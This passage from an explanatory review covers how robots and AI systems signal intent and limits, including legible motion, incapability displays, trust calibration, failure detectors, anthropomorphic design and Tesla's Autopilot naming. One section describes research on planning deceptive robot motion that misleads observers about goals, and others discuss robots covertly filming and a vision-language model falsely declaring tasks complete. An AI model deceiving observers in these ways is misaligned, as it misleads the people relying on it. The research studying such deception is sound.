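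Workers cared about motion more than almost anything else, and above all they wanted it to be consistent, with straight lines and no sudden reversing. To show where a robot was going, they suggested blinkers like a car's, or a sign on its back showing its destination. Nobody suggested that the robot turn early or exaggerate its path. Even when they played a robot meeting someone head-on, they waved or pretended to flash a blinker.

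That is weaker evidence against legible motion than it sounds, because people may not think of a signal they have never seen, and most of these workers assumed at first that the robots were too simple to take account of them. They also recommended that robots keep to one side of an aisle so that anyone approaching could see where to pass. The more successful robots in the corridor experiment also used their position to show the passing side early. Fraune and Knepper had not yet tested any of the recommendations in the field.

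People can mistake evidence about one ability for evidence about another. After a robot halted for no visible reason, a worker decided that it had good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." But the robot would also have to detect the person, and the worker had no information about its sensors. Many workers asked for the robots to indicate when they had detected someone, for example by stopping briefly. Such a signal would be honest only if the robot never gave it when stopping for another reason.

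### Motion compared with lights, sound and text

The workers' preference for explicit signals has some experimental support. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 online participants short clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, turning, passing someone, starting to move or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants chose what it would do next from six options. They were right about 14% of the time with no signal, 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its body, 58% with indicator lights, 82% with a spoken phrase and 88% with written text.

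The test's design partly explains the advantage of words. The robot displayed or spoke phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and "Turn Left" was one of the answers. The videos enlarged the display, and nobody had to read the words in the rain, hear them over traffic or understand them in a foreign language. The body movements came from general principles of animation, and the researchers had not optimised them for legibility. A fair conclusion is that words are clearer when people can see or hear them, but a robot's body is visible from more directions and needs no translation.

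Without a signal, viewers rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although their guesses were slightly less accurate than chance. Body movement tripled their accuracy, but their confidence fell to about 4.2. It therefore improved their calibration as well as their accuracy, though it would have looked like a failure in a survey that measured only confidence. Trust ratings hardly changed between signals. They fell only slightly when the robot leaned one way while its display indicated the other, even though such a contradiction is a good reason to suspect a fault.

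Designers of automated vehicles face the same choice, because there is no driver to exchange glances with someone waiting to cross. Cohen and colleagues mention projects such as AEVITA, which explored how a vehicle could use lights, its surfaces and its movement to show that it is giving way or about to set off. Their own crossing clips are only indirect evidence about such displays, because a pedestrian has less time than a viewer at home, faces a faster and heavier machine than Spot, and is in much more danger from a wrong guess. A display can also indicate that the car is giving way when it fails to brake. Slowing down early is less likely to mislead in this way, because it is already part of giving way.

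### When the observer differs from the model

The formula works only if the robot's cost function matches what the observer considers efficient. Someone who already expects a wide swing, for example, will learn less about the robot's goal from seeing one. To find out why people didn't expect HERB to reach straight for the target, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what path they would expect, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so large that it would have to avoid the other object, another thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and a third imagined it grasping the bottle from above.

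A robot could learn the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates, but this is difficult for an arm with many joints. Or people could get used to the robot's way of moving, which helps somewhat, but less when the motion is unnatural. Changing the cost function can also introduce a problem. When Dragan and Srinivasa added a penalty for approaching obstacles, the legible path still passed closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that made the goal clearer.

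The observer's beliefs about the robot's ability also matter, because they affect her prior. Suppose the right-hand bottle is full and she thinks the robot is too weak to lift it, so she gives that goal a prior of only 10%. The straight reach then raises the probability to about 23% and the exaggerated one to about 69%, compared with 73% and 95% before. Legible motion can persuade her that the robot is going to try to lift the bottle, but it can't show whether the robot will succeed. Designing movements that express inability is a separate problem.

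Exaggerated motion helps less when there are more possible goals. If a third bottle stands on the other side of the target, swinging away from one neighbour moves the arm towards the other, so the most legible path to the middle bottle is the straight one. With remaining costs of 5 for the middle bottle and 6 for each neighbour, and other figures as before, the observer assigns the true goal a probability of only about 58%. In a crowded scene, a light or a spoken word may be the only quick way to identify the target.

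It is also difficult to reveal the goal to several observers at once. Someone sitting opposite the robot can easily see its hand swing to one side, but someone at the end of the table sees the same swing as movement mostly towards or away from them, which is harder to judge. Goyal and colleagues cite planners that keep the revealing part of a movement within a person's field of view. With two people in different places, a planner would have to compromise or favour one of them. The corridor experiments tested one person at a time, so they did not address this problem.

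### The same mathematics used to mislead

A robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also plan motion that misleads the observer. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) keeps the model of the observer but reverses the objective, so the planner searches for the path that leads the observer to assign the true goal the lowest probability. In the two-bottle example, a hand reaching for the right-hand bottle could swing left until the remaining costs were 7 for the right bottle and 4 for the left. The observer would then give the true goal a probability of about 5%.

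Before the planner was built, six people drew deceptive paths for a simple robot. About two-thirds of the drawings exaggerated the motion towards a decoy goal. The others switched between goals or kept the choice ambiguous until late. With small changes to its objective, the planner can reproduce all three strategies by maximising the probability of a decoy, alternating between goals, or keeping their probabilities equal. In tests with novices, the planned paths were significantly more deceptive than a baseline, and exaggeration towards the decoy worked best, as the model predicted.

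In this model, a deceptive robot has to move more than an honest one. At the point where an honest hand has 4 units of movement left, the deceptive one has 7. By Spence's logic, an early swing is therefore slightly better evidence than a spoken statement of intent, which takes the same effort whether it is true or false. But the difference may be only a second or so of extra movement, and a robot built to win a game, or to get past somebody in a corridor, might gain enough from the deception to outweigh it.

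Dragan and colleagues found that a robot's deception could reduce users' trust, especially when they thought it was intentional. Some users didn't recognise the deception, even afterwards, because they didn't believe a robot was capable of it. When the robot had to deceive the same person several times, the strategy that worked best in a single encounter stopped being effective.

Most misleading motion is probably accidental, like the functional paths in the tea experiment that seemed to head for the wrong cup. The deception model can help prevent it. Before the arm moves, the planner can calculate the probability an observer would assign to the true goal at each point on a path, and reject the path if another goal would look more likely for most of the way.

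## Robot motion that shows a task cannot be done

A robot grips a cup that is too heavy for it and stops. An onlooker can't tell whether it was about to lift, push or pull the cup, or whether it stopped because the cup is too heavy, the software has crashed or it is waiting for permission. She needs to know the cause because the remedy might be to pour out some water, restart the robot or give it permission. Legible motion doesn't help here, because the robot would have to reveal its goal by moving towards it, and it can't move the cup.

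Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, proposed that the robot act out the lift with the rest of its arm. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, as a person's might when straining to lift something heavy. They call this movement an attempt, although it does nothing to raise the cup and the robot plans it only after detecting that it can't continue. The movement is staged, but it is still an honest signal if it leads the onlooker to believe, correctly, that the cup is too heavy.

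### Planning an attempt

The planner starts from two hand positions: the failure point, where the hand grips the cup, and the goal, some distance above it. It then searches for the sequence of arm positions that minimises

dissimilarity to a successful lift + (1/λ) × sum of squared changes in arm position between steps

while the hand stays at the failure point and the arm hits nothing. The second term keeps the motion smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The robot performs the attempt, rewinds it, and repeats both twice more. Planning takes about half a second when the robot's base stays still and a few seconds when it can move, so the robot can do it on the spot.

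Defining dissimilarity is the hard part, because the hand's motion would normally show the lift, but the hand can't move. Kwon and colleagues tried three definitions on a simulated two-armed robot.

One measure compared the arm's joint positions with those at the end of a successful lift. To match them with its hand still on the cup, the robot lowered its elbow, which looks nothing like lifting. Another measure compared the position of each part of the arm with where it would have been in a successful attempt. This worked for the cup but failed when the robot tried to push an immovable shelf. A successful push straightens the arm and brings the elbow inwards, and the robot swung to its left when it tried to match those positions.

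The definition that generalised across tasks made the robot's elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement its hand would have made. If the hand would have gone up, the elbow goes up, and when the robot pushes the shelf, its body moves forward. The same rule produced clear attempts at opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways.

The planner also needs a way to score how well one movement copies another. Kwon and colleagues settled on

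length of the copy × length of the original × (cos θ)ᵏ

where θ is the angle between the two movements and a higher k puts more weight on direction. Suppose the hand would have risen 10 cm. One candidate attempt moves the elbow 10 cm at 10° from vertical, and another moves it 20 cm at 45°. With k = 1 they score 98 and 141, so the bigger, more slanted movement wins. That setting made the robot twist its elbow towards its centre in the cup task. With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, they score 96 and 71 and the straighter movement wins. A third scoring rule, squared distance, gives no credit for exceeding the original movement, and the push it produced was barely visible.

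### What viewers understood

Two preliminary studies, each with 60 people, determined the details of the motion. Viewers found the goal and the cause clearer when the attempt was faster than the rewind, and when the robot made three attempts instead of one.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos online, 24 for each of the five tasks. Half saw the attempts. The other half saw the robot fail repeatedly, as its hand backed away from the cup and returned to it three times at the same speeds. This repetition was the best existing automatic method, and a tougher comparison than a robot that just stops.

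Of those who saw the attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first among four, compared with 60% of those who saw repeated failure. The attempts helped most with the two pushing tasks. Even without them, most people could guess that a robot reaching for a cup meant to lift it.

Participants also ranked five possible causes. The true cause had an average rank of 3.02 after repeated failure, about what random guessing would give, and a clearly better 1.98 after the attempts. Many people still ranked another cause higher. One option was that the robot wasn't strong enough, and the motion looks the same whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak.

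Words might work even better, as they did for the four-legged robot Spot. Han and Yanco (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*. They showed 372 people videos of a robot that couldn't hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly reached for it, and in half the videos it also shook its head. People wanted an explanation in every version. They took the headshake for disobedience and found the purpose of the reaching unclear.

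That reaching was closer to Kwon's repeated failure than to her attempts, so the two results don't contradict each other. But some of Han and Yanco's participants wanted an explanation so that they could fix the robot or change their request. A message such as "The cup is 5 cm too far away" gives them the information to do that, which an elbow movement can't. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a robot without a human form stretched towards a note it couldn't reach, then displayed a failure message. One participant thought the robot "seemed to struggle", while another warned that people might grow impatient with such movements.

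### Calibrated trust or liking

Although both versions of the robot failed at the same task, Kwon's participants rated the one that made attempts as more trustworthy and a better teammate. They were also more willing to help it and to work with it again.

Some of that goodwill is justified, because a person who realises that the cup was too heavy can still give the robot lighter ones, but has reason to give it nothing if they suspect a software crash. Kwon and colleagues hoped that attempts would help people judge what else a robot can do, but they didn't test this. They could have asked viewers which of several other cups the robot could lift, then checked whether the answers were right.

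Without such a test, liking for the robot is a serious alternative explanation. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 people make an omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot. One was mute and made no errors, one was mute and dropped an egg, and one dropped an egg but could talk, looked sad and apologised. Fifteen people chose the talking robot for the job and six chose the faultless one. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.66 for the talking robot, 2.57 for the faultless one and 2.0 for the mute one that dropped an egg.

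The talking robot provided useful information by asking whether people were ready for each egg and warning them before it tried a new way of handing one over. But people couldn't tell from its sad face whether it would drop the next egg, and the sad face made them reluctant to criticise it. One participant told the robot it had got the job, but in the questionnaire gave the job to the faultless version.

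How people use a robot is better evidence of calibration. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters, either driving it themselves or letting it drive. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations of the route and reported how confident it was. People drove more when its confidence was low, and fewer tasks ended in a crater when it reported its confidence than when it did not. The reports therefore improved people's decisions without significantly raising their trust ratings, which is what a calibrating signal should do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) also interprets a small rise in trust in a similar experiment as calibration, but a small rise could mean that people paid little attention.

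### Situations where the robot's choice matters

An attempt reveals a limit only once the robot has reached it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted people to learn about a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, before relying on it. They show users how the policy acts in its critical states. Pagliarani and colleagues describe these as states where a policy is likely to fail, but Huang and colleagues define them as states where the choice of action matters greatly:

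value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

The values are the policy's estimates of how well things will turn out after each action. Suppose that on an open road a car's policy assigns values of 8 to braking, 10 to holding its speed and 9 to accelerating. The best value is only 1 above the average of the three, so the choice hardly matters. If the car in front brakes hard, the values might be 10, −50 and −50. The best value is then 40 above the average, and the state is critical.

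A user can learn from a policy's bad action in a critical state and from which states the policy treats as critical. If none of those states involves stopping for a pedestrian, she should be ready to take over near pedestrians. In a first study using the video game Pong, the 72 participants noticed bad actions but were much less sensitive to missing critical states. Almost half also took control in a critical state after seeing the policy handle a similar one correctly.

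In the main study, 60 people compared two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, one saw a minute of ordinary driving, and one saw random states. Only the group that saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

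This approach requires the user to know the task well and notice what is absent. A single number is easier to use. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, gave 101 people different combinations of information about home robots before showing them a robot succeeding or failing at a chore. Most people considered descriptions of failures useful, but only the robot's estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions. Even with that rate, they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of the chores on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done at least as well.

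### First sessions and standard signals

Pagliarani and colleagues propose first sessions that they call capability onboarding. They note that drivers of partly automated cars often discover a system's limits by watching it fail on their first few drives. Their own example is a soft-armed humanoid that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The designers would compare the contact force the patient expects with the measured force, record overestimates and underestimates separately, and offer demonstrations to patients who overestimate the risk.

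They have not tested this, and the nearest experiment is discouraging. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) had 418 people judge 15 predictions by an AI that classifies skin lesions. Showing them examples of confident or unconfident predictions beforehand did not improve calibration. Showing them that a slight blur or rotation could change the result affected only some case-by-case judgements. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. However, participants never learned which predictions were correct, while someone who watches a robot fail to lift a full cup and then succeed with a half-full one does get that feedback.

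Onboarding can also go out of date. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's software may improve while its user still remembers the first session, or its hardware may wear out while her confidence grows. The sessions would need to be repeated after major changes.

Their more ambitious proposal, from October 2026, is to standardise the signals robots use for capabilities and limitations, as traffic signals are standardised. Today each manufacturer invents its own, so what a person learns from one robot may not apply to the next. The headshake that people mistook for disobedience shows how a signal can be misread when there is no convention. Kwon's method suggests one way to create a convention, since robots with different arms could all follow the rule "copy what the hand would have done".

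The proposal doesn't yet specify the signals, and making them look the same on every robot wouldn't be enough. If one company's robot shows a "may fail" light when its chance of success falls below 95% and another's shows it only below 60%, people who learn the light's meaning from the first robot will overtrust the second when its light is off. A standard would also have to set the threshold and require tests of whether robots meet it.

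### When the robot does not detect the failure

A robot can easily detect that its hand won't rise, but it may not notice that it has lifted the wrong cup. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a model that interprets images and text controlled a robot and declared the task complete too early in 25 episodes. A robot that mistakenly registers a task as complete has no reason to act out an attempt or ask for help. Language models have a similar problem detecting when their answers are wrong.

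Failure detectors can narrow the gap. *SAFE* (2025) found that the internal activity of robot-control models contains information about success and failure that carries over to tasks the detector hasn't seen. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures in tests. The failures it misses could be especially harmful because users will have learned to expect a warning. Raising the alarm when either condition holds catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

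The remaining failures tend to look normal in the model's internal activity. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, check whether a model's internal activity differs from its training data and whether its successive plans disagree. They warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction. An alarm can also come too late to be useful. In one example from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. A language model then wrote an explanation of the failure, but in a test with cups, such explanations identified the right failure in only four cases out of ten.

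People don't seem to compensate for a robot's poor self-knowledge. Conlon and colleagues gave some participants confidence reports chosen at random, and people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A confident report from a robot that is about to fail could therefore do more harm than no report. A record of past attempts at similar tasks is safer in this respect, because whoever compiles it can count failures that the robot never noticed. In Sheidlower's study, about as many people said they preferred such records as said they preferred the robot's own estimates.

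## What appearance, voice and product names lead people to expect

People first judge a machine by its face, voice, body and name, and few check its record before they use it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Pagliarani and colleagues cite, speaks of a robot's "appearance promise", which its makers break if its looks imply abilities it doesn't have.

A firmly held first impression can lead to large losses. In the earlier example, delegating a task is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 80% reliable, and delegating to one that is 60% reliable loses an average of 10 each time. Suppose a user concludes from an agent's polished appearance that it is 90% reliable, and gives this impression as much weight as ten tasks she had watched. If the agent then succeeds 60% of the time, her estimate falls to 80% after five tasks, with an average loss of 50. If she gives the impression as much weight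 as 100 tasks, her estimate takes 50 tasks to fall that far, with an average loss of 500.

### What each cue suggests

A robot's eyes suggest that it can see and is looking where they point. A soft body suggests gentle contact, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a soft arm can still cause harm if it moves fast or releases stored elastic energy. They argue that audiences have learned from decades of fiction to associate large eyes with kindness and an armoured humanoid body with competence. They cite evidence that exposure to fictional robots raised people's expectations of real ones, and that cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy.

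Fluent language suggests understanding, and a human voice also suggests personality and feeling. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people attributed personalities to crude synthetic voices and treated the computers politely. Participants also credited a computer with stereotypically male or female expertise depending on its voice, although a computer's voice is unrelated to what it knows. Speech gives a stronger impression of a person than text does, even to listeners who know it is artificial, because people automatically interpret intonation, accent and emotion as signs of identity and social intent.

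### Matching a robot's look to its task

Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, tested whether people prefer a robot whose looks and manner suit the task or the most attractive and cheerful robot for every job. They drew 12 robot heads and asked people which robots they would choose for various jobs. People preferred more human-like robots for jobs that required more social contact. In two further experiments, people complied more with a robot whose manner matched the seriousness of the task.

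These experiments measured preference and compliance, and a good match can increase both without making people's beliefs about the robot more accurate. A serious manner suits a medical robot whether or not it gives good medical advice. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want a robot's appearance to fit its actual capabilities as well as its role. They cite evidence that people are less disappointed with a robot and judge it more favourably when its presentation sets low expectations than when it oversells the robot.

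### Measured effects of human-like chatbots

Critics of human-like design often assume that it makes people trust a system too much. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 2,400 people in six countries, who knew they were talking to a language model. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied its response speed. It was also warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and gave prompt, factual replies.

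People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but no more competent, intelligent or conscious. Neither questionnaires nor a game that rewarded participants according to their choices showed higher trust in every country. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that a chatbot's picture, name and writing style had no significant direct effect on people's trust in its competence or their emotional trust in it. In the experiment, 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. A human-like writing style raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and a photograph of a person raised them by 0.20. Calling the chatbot David instead of giving it a code number made almost no difference to these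 ratings.

However, people who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence. The writing style raised perceived human-likeness by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation were causal, this would increase trust in competence by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.06 between two halves of this sample, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. The experiment is good evidence that small changes in presentation don't change trust much, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a much more human-like system, such as one with a realistic voice.

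*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether people's decisions depended on how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its replies to their context. Participants chose whether to approve or reject something, discussed it with the AI, and chose again. Between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection, and the final results were similar for every version of the AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted how far people relied on it, but the other kinds of trust did not.

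If people's reliance on a chatbot depends mainly on how competent it seems, a friendly style is less dangerous than critics fear. Critics should then focus more on cues that suggest expertise, such as a chatbot presenting itself as a doctor. But the investment study and Schimmelpfennig's both used brief text conversations, and Schimmelpfennig's chatbot ran on a model from August 2024, so they can't show what months of conversation with a current voice system would do.

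### Three kinds of robotic deception

Whether a human-like design deceives people also depends on what it leads them to believe. The philosopher Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally have of that signal, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or of somebody else. He distinguishes three kinds:

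- **External state deception** concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot without a camera has eyes that seem to look at people.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming through a concealed camera.

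Human-like design can be a form of superficial state deception or hidden state deception. It can't be external state deception on its own, because a human-like face or voice doesn't represent anything about the outside world. Eyes that can't see are superficial state deception if the manufacturer added them to make buyers think the robot was more capable. Hidden state deception is possible because people expect something with a face to have roughly human senses, so they may not suspect that it can see behind itself or in infrared.

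Danaher doesn't think the superficial kind is usually deception. He accepts that painted-on eyes can mislead people, but argues that seeing more of the robot's behaviour will correct the mistake. They can check whether its gaze follows them around the room, or whether it can describe their clothes. If its behaviour is consistent and complete enough, he thinks people are justified in believing it has the capacity it appears to have.

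Checking is a reasonable way to find out whether a robot can see, but somebody has to do it. A visitor who sees two eyes and assumes the robot will avoid her has already taken a risk. Her belief is false when she acts on it, so the eyes are a dishonest signal even if more time with the robot would have corrected it.

Danaher considers hidden state deception much worse, and he calls it betrayal when a companion robot does it. A robot that shares experiences with its owner and shows affection encourages the loyalty and trust people give to friends. If it secretly collects information for its manufacturer, it exploits a relationship that its own friendly signals created. He adds that this counts as betrayal only if such a relationship can be genuine, which is one reason he rejects the view that a robot's displays of affection are always fake.

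Public opinion partly supports his ranking. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study in which 498 people judged one example of each kind of deception. A care robot lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease to spare her distress, a cleaning robot filmed without telling anyone, and a shop robot pretended to be in pain. People disapproved most of the secret filming, but they also considered the false display of pain deceptive and disapproved of it more than of the lie to the patient. The examples also differed in motive, which may explain some of the difference in disapproval.

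### Whether users knowingly accept the fiction

Defenders of human-like design reply that nobody is fooled. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) uses stage magic to discuss talking machines. Spectators at a magic show know they are watching an illusion, and they enjoy it. Someone who thanks a voice assistant might likewise be joining in a performance.

The comparison holds best when nobody relies on the performance for anything outside it. Spectators don't plan their finances around a magician's powers, but the user of an investment chatbot may invest her savings on its advice. She can also know that the chatbot, David, is a machine and still misjudge what kind of machine it is, including whether it understands bonds.

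Some evidence suggests that people attribute more to a chatbot than a shared fiction would require. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes to a chatbot that they knew was an AI and that had been instructed not to attribute human characteristics to itself. About 75% then rated it as at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Most mentioned practical matters, such as the flow of the conversation or the speed of its replies. Many of the ratings may therefore have been quick impressions rather than settled beliefs.

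Another defence, from Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, is that emotional cues don't depend on belief. As Danaher explains their view, such cues trigger immediate reactions that help people and robots to coordinate, so they should be judged by how well they do this, not by whether they match an inner state. This weakens the charge of deception, since someone who forms no false belief hasn't been deceived in the usual sense. It also weakens the reply that users are safe because they know the truth, since knowing that a robot has no feelings may not prevent a reaction that doesn't depend on belief. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied with irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy.

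The strongest practical argument for human-like cues is that people already know how to use them. They can ask a question aloud without learning any commands, and can tell from a turned head where a robot is attending. Dietrich Manzey, who co-authored a meta-analysis of experiments on human-like robots, told Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that human-like design generally improved people's perceptions of robots, their attitudes and their reactions. But the analysis found no evidence that it made robots seem safer or improved performance on joint tasks.

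A designer can keep much of the convenience of these cues by connecting each one to the function it suggests. If a robot's only camera is behind its eyes, and the eyelids close when the camera is off, people who treat the eyes like a person's will be right about what the robot can see.

### Displays of feeling

People can test whether a robot sees by watching whether it avoids a chair, but there is no agreed test of whether a robot that seems sad feels anything. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argues that "simulated feeling is never feeling", and objects that a robot which cries or expresses concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual.

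Danaher answers that people can't observe one another's feelings either. He knows directly that he loves his partner, but she has to judge his love by his behaviour. If consistent behaviour is good enough evidence for her, he argues, neither biology nor the presence of a brain gives a decisive reason to ignore such behaviour in a robot. His claim is about what people are justified in believing, and he leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

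This argument is harder to apply to chatbots than to people, because language models learn to write about emotions from human text and their developers can change how much emotion they display. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the same model warm or matter-of-fact by changing its instructions. If a model's instructions determine whether it writes "I missed you", regardless of anything it might feel, the words are very weak evidence of feeling.

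The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its real capacities and moral status, meaning how much its interests matter for its own sake. A design can evoke too strong a reaction, as when someone makes a serious sacrifice for a chatbot that feels nothing, or too weak a reaction, as when people casually mistreat a machine that can suffer. It can also evoke the wrong kind of reaction. The principle extends trust calibration from how much people rely on a system to how much they care about it. Companion chatbots are especially likely to evoke too much concern, because their makers can use displays of emotion to keep customers.

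Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, drew a stricter conclusion in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He warned that developers could soon combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory and claims of subjective experience into a system that seemed conscious. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he worried that many people would believe they were, become attached to them and campaign for their rights. He wanted developers to avoid the outward marks of consciousness, so that an AI never claims to suffer or feel emotions such as jealousy or shame.

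Suleyman's proposal would reduce false claims of feeling if current systems feel nothing. But if nobody knows whether a system has experiences, a built-in statement that it has none is also unsupported. Developers can train a model to deny feelings as easily as to profess them, so the denial is equally weak evidence. If a future system did have feelings, a trained denial would be hidden state deception by Danaher's definition, and it would make people less likely to notice that the denial was false.

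Suleyman can reply that designers have to choose some default, and that mistaken attachment is already a problem while machine suffering is speculative. That is a good reason to discourage emotional displays, but a much weaker reason to have a model assert that it feels nothing. A developer can forbid plainly false claims, such as that a chatbot had a lonely childhood or spent the night worrying about a user. When a user asks whether the model feels anything, the developer can have it answer that researchers don't know and that its own words are poor evidence. This answer might make a sceptical user take machine feeling more seriously, but it should raise doubts in a user who is sure that the chatbot loves her.

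### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can mislead people about an ability that is much easier to test. Tesla began using the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016 for driver-assistance systems that require a driver to stay alert and ready to take over. In Danaher's terms, the names suggested a capacity that the cars lacked, although the signal came from the company rather than the car.

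The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) describes the department's complaint about Tesla's advertising from May 2021 onwards. Besides the two product names, the department objected to Tesla's statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared, and still couldn't at the time of the ruling. The department says it made its formal accusations in November 2023.

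Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had repeatedly disclosed the need for supervision. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported that Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech and that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting.

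An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found both names misleading. The ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity and called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

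Tesla complied. It had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The department therefore did not suspend either licence. But Tesla had sued four days earlier to reverse the ruling, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether they could leave the driving to the car.

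Electrek, which is sharply critical of Tesla, reports that a poll by the company's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names, which means that most were not. KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* quotes Tesla's objection that "not one single customer" had come forward in the case. It also quotes an owner who knew that she had to keep her hands on the wheel because the car would otherwise give her a "strike". She had learned from the car's behaviour what its name obscured. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence against confusion, because a driver who wrongly believes that the car can drive itself doesn't know that she has anything to complain about.

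In a separate lawsuit, buyers accuse Tesla of misrepresenting whether its cars have the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported in October that a federal appeals court had stopped thousands of them from suing as a group, because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the disputed statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The ruling shows why a regulator may find it easier than buyers to challenge a misleading signal, since the California department could base its case on the advertisements themselves, while the buyers had to show who had seen the statement.

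The same month, Tesla began calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). It kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Dutch regulators, who had approved a more restricted version in April, said that a vehicle with the system "is not self-driving". Drivers have to supervise the car in both markets. The word "Assisted" makes this clear in the European name, while the American name relies on the word in brackets.

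## Whether AI systems say they are AI

Someone who rings a health helpline may not know whether a person or an AI has answered. If she thinks she is talking to a nurse, she will assume that the nurse has years of experience with real patients and a licence that can be revoked. Neither assumption holds for an AI, however good its advice is.

People could once guess from a robotic voice or stilted phrasing that they were talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that people can no longer rely on such clues. They cite evidence that language models can pass for human in extended text conversations, and they note that newer speech systems can listen and talk at the same time. Companies also build these systems into phone lines and messaging services where people expect a human. People are therefore much less likely to realise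 they are talking to an AI unless somebody deliberately discloses it.

### Labels, watermarks and the model's own answer

A disclosure can appear in the interface, in a hidden mark on the content, or in the model's replies. Different people control each one, and each can fail in its own way.

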